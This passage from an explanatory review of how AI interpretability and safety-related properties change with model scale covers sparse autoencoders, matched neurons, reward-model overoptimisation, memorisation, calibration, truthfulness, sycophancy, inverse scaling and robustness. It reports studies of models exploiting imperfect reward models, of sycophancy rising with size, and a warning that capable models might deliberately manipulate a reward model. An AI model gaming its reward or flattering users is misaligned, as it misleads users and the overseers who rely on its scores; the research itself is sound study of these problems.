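error = exp(−0.50 + 0.26 ln k − 0.017 ln n − 0.042 ln k · ln n) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k).

An error of 1 is no better than always predicting the average hidden state. The first term falls as a power of n, and the second is a floor that depends only on k. The formula gives these errors:

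| Active features per token | 131,072 features | 16.8 million features | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 128 | 0.34 | 0.23 | 0.18 |

With 32 active features, making the list 128 times as long lowers the error from 0.42 to 0.30, and no list, however long, could lower it below 0.20. The team had not expected a floor and suggested that part of the hidden state might be unstructured noise. The formula applies only when few features are active, since reconstruction becomes trivial once their number approaches the width of the model. *The Geometric Wall* (2026) points out that Gao and colleagues established their law at only one layer of GPT-4, five-sixths of the way through the network.

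They also varied the size of the language model, using a series of models with the same design as GPT-4. With k fixed, larger models needed more features to reach the same error, and the error fell more slowly as features were added. A given number of features therefore captures less of a larger model. Guide Labs reports the opposite trend with model size, but it measures something different. It trains its models to fit a fixed list of concepts, while an autoencoder has to describe whatever an ordinary model has learned. The autoencoder result is also consistent with the idea that larger models use superposition to hold many more features.

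Reconstruction error can also make an autoencoder look better than it is. When Gao and colleagues replaced a hidden state in GPT-4 with their 16-million-feature autoencoder's reconstruction, GPT-4's loss rose to that of a model trained with 10% of its compute. By an older measure, which compares the damage with that from deleting the hidden state, the same autoencoder preserved 98.2% of performance. They also note that an autoencoder with infinitely many features could reconstruct everything perfectly with one active feature per token, yet people would learn nothing from it.

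They therefore tested the features in other ways, for example by checking whether any single feature could identify sentiment or the language of a text. Results generally improved as the list of features grew. Having more features active at once helped with such checks up to a point but made it harder to describe a feature by the word patterns that trigger it, so which autoencoder counts as more interpretable depends on the test.

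### Different seeds, different features

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that autoencoders trained on the same model and data often learned features with little overlap, even when they differed only in their random starting values. If autoencoders found the features a model really uses, two trained this way should find largely the same ones.

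Different sets of features can reconstruct the same data equally well, just as two people can describe every location on a map using different directions. One might give its distance north and east of a starting point, and the other its distance northeast and northwest. Preferring short descriptions narrows the choice but doesn't always leave only one. A smooth scaling law for reconstruction error therefore does not imply that the features stabilize as the autoencoder grows.

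Madsen and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Korznikov and others in which autoencoders with random components did as well as fully trained ones on two common tests, finding known concepts and editing the model's behaviour. Guide Labs has a commercial interest in the weaknesses of this rival approach, but its criticism matches the findings of Paulo and Belrose.

This adds a third source of instability to autoencoder-based explanations of decisions, besides editing the text and retraining the language model. An auditor could keep the text and the language model the same, retrain only the autoencoder, and get a different explanation. None of the autoencoder laws described here predicts how often that would happen.

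### Neurons in larger models

Before sparse autoencoders became common, researchers tried to explain individual neurons. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills and colleagues (2023) had a language model describe what activates a neuron, then scored the description by how well it predicted the neuron's activity. Descriptions of neurons in larger models scored worse. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) found that larger vision models were no more interpretable than smaller ones.

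Both results are still reasons not to assume that larger networks are easier to interpret, but the score used by Bills and colleagues has a known flaw. Gao and colleagues describe a feature that responds to "stop" in "don't stop" or "can't stop". The explanation "the word stop" scores highly, even though it wrongly covers every other use of the word. This happens because the score depends more on whether an explanation includes the right cases than on whether it excludes the wrong ones. Gao and colleagues found that this problem worsened as autoencoders grew and their features became more specific, so a trend in the score can partly reflect how specific the features are.

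*Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (Dravid, Bahri and colleagues, 2026) suggests that averages over all neurons hide two groups whose selectivity diverges as models grow. The researchers looked for neurons that recur in separately trained models. They ran the same 10 million tokens through two language models and compared the activity of every neuron in one with that of every neuron in the other. Two neurons match if each is the other's closest counterpart, and the researchers call the matched neurons Rosetta Neurons.

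In language models with roughly 100 million to 30 billion parameters, the number of matches grew as a power of the total number of neurons, with an exponent between 0.5 and 0.7. With an exponent of 0.6, ten times as many neurons would give about four times as many matches, so the share of neurons that match would fall by about 60%. Vision models with up to 5 billion parameters gave similar exponents, and all the fits had an R² of about 0.99. Untrained networks produced few matches and no trend, so the matching procedure alone is unlikely to have created the curve.

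The team explains the exponent as the result of features competing for neurons. Rank the features by importance and suppose that importance falls as r^(−b), where r is the rank and b is greater than 1. A network has a limited capacity for giving features neurons of their own, in proportion to its number of neurons, N. Making a muddled feature clearer helps more than further polishing a clear one. The best allocation then gives feature r a clarity of

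(r₀/r)^b − 1

up to a cutoff rank r₀, and leaves all later features mixed together. The total clarity up to the cutoff grows roughly as r₀^b. It can't exceed the capacity, so r₀ grows as N^(1/b). A neuron devoted to one important feature is likely to have a counterpart in another network, while mixtures differ from one network to the next. With b = 5/3, the number of matches therefore grows as N^0.6.

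Any exponent below 1 corresponds to some value of b, so the exponent alone is a weak test of this theory. The theory also predicts that matched neurons should become clearer in larger models while the rest stay mixed, which is a better test. In Pythia models, the output of matched neurons became more concentrated on a few tokens as model size increased, while the average for other neurons hardly changed. For vision models, a language model judged whether the 20 images that most activated each neuron had a single theme. The proportion of neurons whose images did rose with model size among matched neurons and fell among the others. Dravid and colleagues caution that both measures are only proxies, because researchers have no agreed definition of a neuron with a single meaning.

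In one example, the team used a single matched neuron from a Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters to pick out JavaScript from a collection of code in several languages. It scored 0.98 on a scale where 1 is perfect. An unmatched neuron that also responded to JavaScript scored 0.09, only slightly better than random selection at 0.06.

This split could reconcile the new findings with the older ones. As an invented example, suppose that 20% of neurons in a small model are matched, with an average clarity of 0.5, and the rest average 0.2. The overall average is 0.26. In a model with ten times as many neurons, the matched share falls to 8%. If the matched neurons improve to 0.7 and the others slip to 0.18, the overall average drops to 0.22. Random sampling would then make the larger model look harder to interpret, although it has four times as many matched neurons and they are clearer on average.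 Testing this explanation would require scoring matched and unmatched neurons separately with the methods used in 2023.

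## Scale trends in calibration, truthfulness, robustness and memorisation

Researchers tracked many other properties across model sizes before anyone measured explanation stability. Two of these efforts, on reward models and memorisation, produced fitted formulas. Others produced trends that reversed when researchers tested larger models or changed the question format.

### Optimising against an imperfect reward model

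The best-supported formula concerns reward models. Developers train a reward model to predict which of two answers a person would prefer, then use its scores to improve a language model. Because the reward model only approximates people's preferences, optimising too strongly for its scores makes the answers worse, a problem researchers call overoptimisation.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how quickly overoptimization sets in. Because human judgements are expensive, they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used most of these labels to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised against each proxy using best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one the proxy scores highest,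 and reinforcement learning, which changes the language model itself.

They measured the amount of optimisation by the KL divergence, which says how far the distribution of answers has moved from the original model's. For best-of-n sampling it equals ln n − (n − 1)/n. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in the gold score is

best-of-n: R = d(α − β·d)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β·ln d).

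The constant α sets the initial benefit and β the damage that builds up. In the first formula the score peaks at d = α/(2β), with a height of α²/(4β). Halving β therefore doubles the best achievable score and quadruples the KL divergence at which it occurs. With α = 1 and two invented values of β, the formula gives these gains:

| Answers sampled, n | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 60,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
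| KL divergence | 1.4 | 3.6 | 5.9 | 10.0 |
| Gain with β = 0.3 | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.66 | 0.16 |
| Gain with β = 0.1 | 1.04 | 1.54 | 1.84 | 2.16 |

β fell smoothly as the proxy reward model grew, roughly in line with the logarithm of its parameter count. The team chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000 and found that the formula still held. The law was therefore tested as a prediction for the amount of optimisation, but only fitted to existing data for reward-model size. The team also left out two even smaller proxies that were barely better than chance and did not follow the trend.

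The team had much less evidence on the size of the language model being optimised, since they tested only models with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. The larger model gained less from optimisation, but both models' scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence. The team also found weak evidence that reward models with the same loss on held-out comparisons are equally robust to optimisation, regardless of their size. If so, a larger reward model helps mainly because it predicts preferences better.

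Later work has extended the law. Some newer methods train directly on preferences without a separate reward model, and *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula fits them too, with half the error of a quadratic curve. The 2022 team had found no clean rule for the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose that the best achievable gain grows as

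√min(ln M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence allowed. The square root comes from a simple selection problem. The highest of m random draws from a bell curve lies about √(2 ln m) standard deviations above the mean, and M comparisons can provide information about at most 2M answers.

They tested this with proxies trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, √(ln M) had an R² of 0.992, against 0.990 for ln M, 0.803 for √M and 0.571 for M. The data clearly rule out fast growth, but the evidence for √(ln M) over ln M is weaker. Statistical tests favoured √(ln M) for the two larger proxies when the labels were free of noise, but ln M fitted slightly better for the smallest proxy when the labels were noisy. If the gain is proportional to √(ln M), using 500 times as many comparisons, from 600 to 300,000, raises the gain by only 40%.

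Nearly all the "preferences" behind these laws come from another model rather than from people, and more data of the same kind can't fix that limitation. Gao, Schulman and Hilton warn that their law may break down once models are capable enough to manipulate a reward model deliberately.

### Memorised text

In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) counted a passage as memorised if a model reproduced 50 tokens of it exactly when given the text that preceded them in the training data. They tested four GPT-Neo models, with 125 million to 6 billion parameters, on about 500,000 passages from the models' training text. The memorised share rose by 19 percentage points with each tenfold increase in model size, and a linear fit against the logarithm of model size had an R² of 0.998.

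A better text predictor might complete a passage correctly without having memorised it. To test for this, the researchers gave the same passages to GPT-2 models, which were trained on different text. GPT-2 completed about 6% of them, compared with 40% for a GPT-Neo model of similar size, and larger GPT-2 models did no better. Few studies of other properties control for capability this directly.

Carlini and colleagues measured the 19-point increase for a model ten times as large on a sample that deliberately included many passages occurring hundreds of times in the training set. Repeated text is much easier to memorise, so the result does not mean that the larger model memorises another 19% of its training data, although a later paper describes it that way. The 6-billion-parameter model also reproduced more of the passages when given more preceding text, rising from 33% after 50 tokens to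 65% after 450.

This law was fitted to only four model sizes, and it can't hold indefinitely, since the line rises from 40% at 1.3 billion parameters to 100% at about 2 trillion. *A Multi-Perspective Analysis of Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that the number of fully memorised sentences rose more between 70 million and 2.8 billion parameters than between 2.8 and 12 billion, and takes this as a sign of limited capacity. But the first interval is a fortyfold increase in size and the second only about fourfold. Carlini and colleagues' line would give rises of 30 and 12 percentage points over these intervals, so the smaller second rise alone does not show that memorisation is levelling off.

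### Calibration and later training

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. If it gives 80% confidence to each of 100 answers and 70 are correct, it is overconfident by 10 percentage points. Expected calibration error averages these gaps over groups of answers with similar confidence.

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) measured calibration error in four Anthropic models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters. On a large collection of multiple-choice tasks, calibration improved with size in almost all cases. Larger models were also better at judging whether their own answers were correct. The study fitted no formula, so the result is a scale trend, though one developer built all four models by the same method.

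The models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions that listed all the options with letters beside them. Replacing the last option with "none of the above" made both accuracy and calibration much worse, even for the largest model.

Calibration also worsened after reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model towards answers that people prefer. The models looked badly overconfident. Kadavath and colleagues largely fixed this by raising the temperature to 2.5, which means dividing the model's scores by 2.5 before converting them into probabilities. With two options, this turns a confidence of 95% into 76%. The models had therefore kept the information about which answers were doubtful, although the team cautioned that more intensive training might distort it too much for such a simple fix.

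The link between calibration and capability nearly disappears across different developers' models. *Safetywashing* found a correlation of 20% between accuracy and calibration among chat models, and 2.5% among models without chat training. For the same models, the correlation was 95.5% when the researchers measured calibration with the Brier score, as some studies do. The Brier score adds the calibration error to a second term that shrinks as a model becomes more accurate. Suppose one model is right 60% of the time and always 60% confident, and another is right 90% of the time and always 90% confident. Both are perfectly calibrated, but on yes-or-no questions the first has a Brier score (its mean squared error) of 0.24 and the second 0.09.

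Models also differ in how often they guess when they don't know an answer. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures this by counting how often a model gave a wrong answer instead of declining, among the questions it didn't answer correctly. In September 2026, the firm listed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 as the most accurate model, with 67% of all questions right, but three other models had the lowest rates of guessing. The lowest rate, 1%, was for MiniCPM5-1B, which has 1 billion parameters, and the next, 12%, was for a model with 3 billion.

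The most accurate model is therefore not necessarily the least likely to guess. A weak model can easily achieve a low guessing rate by declining nearly every question.

### Truthfulness and sycophancy

In 2021, larger language models seemed to be less truthful. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) contains 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a common misconception. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 model replied, "You smash a mirror," while the largest predicted seven years of bad luck. A model trained to imitate web text may learn popular errors, and a larger one may learn them better.

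The largest models in each family were generally the least truthful. In the GPT-Neo and GPT-J series, the largest model was 17% less truthful than one 60 times smaller. Larger models did better on questions worded in the same style that did not involve a misconception, which suggests that the wording style did not cause their lower truthfulness.

Two features of the test helped produce the trend. The researchers counted "No comment" and irrelevant truths as truthful, which favours small models that say little. They had also tried 437 of the questions on the largest GPT-3 model and discarded candidates it consistently answered correctly. This selection would make that model look worse, but it can't so easily explain the trend in GPT-Neo and GPT-J, which had different training data.

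The trend did not last. Kadavath and colleagues found no decline with size when their models could see the answer options before choosing. In 2024, *Safetywashing* reported that more capable models generally did better on TruthfulQA, with a correlation between score and general capability of 81% in chat models and 70% in models without chat training.

Sycophancy, the tendency to repeat a user's opinion back to them, has increased with model size more consistently across studies. Perez and others reported the increase in 2022. *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (2023) repeated three of their tests on Google's PaLM models and found a rise of 19.8% from 8 to 62 billion parameters and another 10.0% from 62 to 540 billion. Training the models to follow instructions increased sycophancy at every size. *Safetywashing* found that more capable models tended to be more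 sycophantic, with a correlation of −67% between capability and avoiding sycophancy.

But training can alter this scale trend. In the 2023 paper, simple synthetic data reduced sycophancy. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) looks for the training stages at which it appears.

### The Inverse Scaling Prize

In *Inverse Scaling*, McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023) ran a public contest to find tasks on which larger models did worse and to learn how common such tasks were. They tested the entries on several model families spanning five orders of magnitude in training compute, including private models that entrants could not use to select their examples. Of the 99 submissions, 11 won third prizes. None won a higher prize, because no task demonstrated serious enough real-world consequences.

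The organisers identified four likely causes:

| Cause | Example of a larger model's mistake |
|---|---|
| Familiar text overrides the instruction | Told to repeat a sentence containing a typo, it corrects the typo |
| The training text contains the same error | It fails to infer from "if P then Q" and "not Q" that P is false |
| An easier task resembles the real one | Asked what a beagle is *not*, it answers "dog" |
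| The examples in the prompt mislead | It approves a bet with a 94% chance of losing $50 because the bet happened to win $5 |

People agreed with the intended answers in at least 98% of cases on every task, so ambiguous questions can't explain the declines.

Many of these trends reversed in a larger model. In *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022) tested PaLM models with 1 to 540 billion parameters. The largest was trained with more than four times the compute of any model in the contest. On six of the 11 tasks, scores fell and then rose as model size increased. Four tasks still showed inverse scaling, and scores on the remaining one improved throughout.

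Wei, Kim and colleagues suggest that medium-sized models have learned an easier, misleading task, while the largest can identify the real one. A small model that picks at random between two options scores 50%, a medium one that ignores the word "not" and reliably picks the wrong option scores near zero, and a large one that takes "not" into account can score near 100%. They call this explanation speculative and did not test it.

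An upturn in the curve doesn't mean that the problem is solved, since on several of the U-shaped tasks the largest model did no better than the smallest. Adding a single worked example to the prompt made the four remaining declines flat or U-shaped. On one task in the contest, performance improved with scale at first and then worsened. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) extends the search for such cases to reasoning length, presenting tasks on which longer reasoning lowers accuracy.

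These reversals are a particular problem for the Workday study, which can't detect one with only two sizes per decoder family. Nobody knows whether a worked example in the prompt would change the trend in flip rates.

### Robustness to altered inputs

A model is robust if it keeps giving acceptable answers when someone alters the input, accidentally or deliberately. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) studied deliberate attacks on the Pythia and Qwen2.5 families. Size improved robustness more reliably after a little adversarial training, which trains a model on inputs designed to make it fail. With more of this training, the failure rate fell below 5% for models of every size.

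Larger models needed fewer rounds of adversarial training to reach a given level of robustness, but more total compute. When they were more robust than smaller models at the start, they stayed so, but the training did not widen the gap. The relation between size and robustness therefore depends on the training method, and a developer with a fixed compute budget might get more robustness by training a smaller model for longer.

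Robustness does not always improve with size. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) tested three released reward models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. The 3-billion-parameter model was generally the most robust, although robustness to one kind of attack fell steadily with size. All three models were trained on the same 26 million preference pairs but started from different versions of Llama, so size was not the only difference between them.

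Results for ordinary edits are similar at the largest model sizes. In the *FLUKE* tests, the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 was less robust than the 70-billion-parameter version to seven of the 11 kinds of edit, mostly by a few percentage points. A forecast based on the two smaller sizes would have been much too optimistic about the largest model's robustness.

### Whether errors become more consistent

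A related question is whether a model that fails does so in the same way each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, split errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the error in a model's average behaviour, and variance is how much its behaviour changes between attempts. A model that always picks the same wrong option has bias but no variance. The researchers define error-incoherence as variance divided by total error. Incoherence can rise while a model improves. For example, if bias² falls from 0.20 to 0.02 and variance from 0.20 to 0.08, total error falls from 0.40 to 0.10, but incoherence rises from 50% to 80%.

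The researchers measured the effect of size using Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters and at least 30 attempts per question. They sorted the questions by how long the largest model reasoned about them, as a rough guide to difficulty. As the models grew, their errors became more consistent on easy questions and less consistent on the hardest ones, although the researchers describe the trend on the hardest questions as noisy.

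They also fitted separate power laws to bias and variance. On the hardest questions, variance fell more slowly than bias, so it made up a growing share of the error. For example, if variance and bias start equal and fall with exponents of 0.3 and 0.5 respectively, variance makes up 72% of the remaining error after a hundredfold increase in size.

The team found a similar pattern in a controlled experiment, where they trained Transformers of several sizes to imitate a program that minimises a function step by step. Larger models got closer to the minimum, but their bias fell much faster than their variance. In this task, the models learned the right goal before they learned to pursue it consistently.

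Length of reasoning had a clearer effect on the consistency of errors than model size did. Errors became less consistent as models reasoned for longer or took more actions, in every setting the team tested. Averaging several attempts reduced the variance, as expected.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced systems are more likely to fail through unpredictable accidents than by consistently pursuing a wrong goal. Their results on model size are too mixed to support that conclusion strongly. The tasks also had clear, correct targets, and the researchers expect bias to dominate when developers have trained a model towards the wrong objective.

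The split by difficulty matters for explanations. The Workday texts were film reviews and news items, which are usually easy for large models. If explanations behave like answers, they could become more stable on such texts as models grow but still vary a great deal on the difficult cases that an auditor would most want explained. Testing this would require measuring flip rates separately for easy and hard texts.

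### When a safety score measures capability

*Safetywashing*, by Ren and others, presents a method for checking whether a trend in a safety score merely reflects the trend in capability. The researchers collected the scores of 26 chat models on about a dozen capability benchmarks, including tests of mathematics, common sense and medical knowledge. They put the scores on a common scale and used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination that varied most across models. This combination, which they used as a single capability score, accounted for 71% of the variation in the benchmark scores.

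They then ranked the models by capability and by their score on each safety benchmark, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. On each benchmark, a higher score means safer behaviour.

| Safety benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Knowledge of everyday ethics (ETHICS) | 82% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 81% |
| Quality of conversation (MT-Bench) | 79% |
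| Understanding altered text (AdvGLUE) | 66% |
| Equal treatment of groups in decisions (Discrim-Eval) | 33% |
| Resisting human-written attempts to bypass safeguards | −31% |
| Avoiding sycophancy | −67% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −88% |

For comparison, the capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 67.5% on average. By that standard, the first three safety benchmarks are hard to distinguish from additional capability tests.

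AdvGLUE is the closest to the Workday study, because its alterations include typos, replaced words and paraphrases. The unaltered tasks had a correlation of 62%, so adding the alterations did nothing to separate robustness from capability. Flip rates under similar edits could well have the same problem, but *Safetywashing* did not cover explanations.

An improvement can still be real when it correlates highly with another property. If larger models repeat fewer misconceptions, their users benefit whatever the cause. A correlation can't show which of two related properties causes the other, and models from one family are not fully independent data points.

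A partial correlation would be a first test for explanation stability. It estimates how closely two quantities are related after allowing for a third. Suppose that stability has a correlation of 0.80 with the logarithm of model size and 0.85 with capability, and that size and capability have a correlation of 0.90. The partial correlation between stability and size is then

(0.80 − 0.85 × 0.90) / √((1 − 0.85²)(1 − 0.90²)) = 0.15.

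Capability would account for almost all of the apparent effect of size. These numbers are invented, and six models are too few to estimate the real ones. *Safetywashing* recommends that every new safety evaluation report its correlation with capability. Doing so for the Workday study would require the missing accuracy figures.
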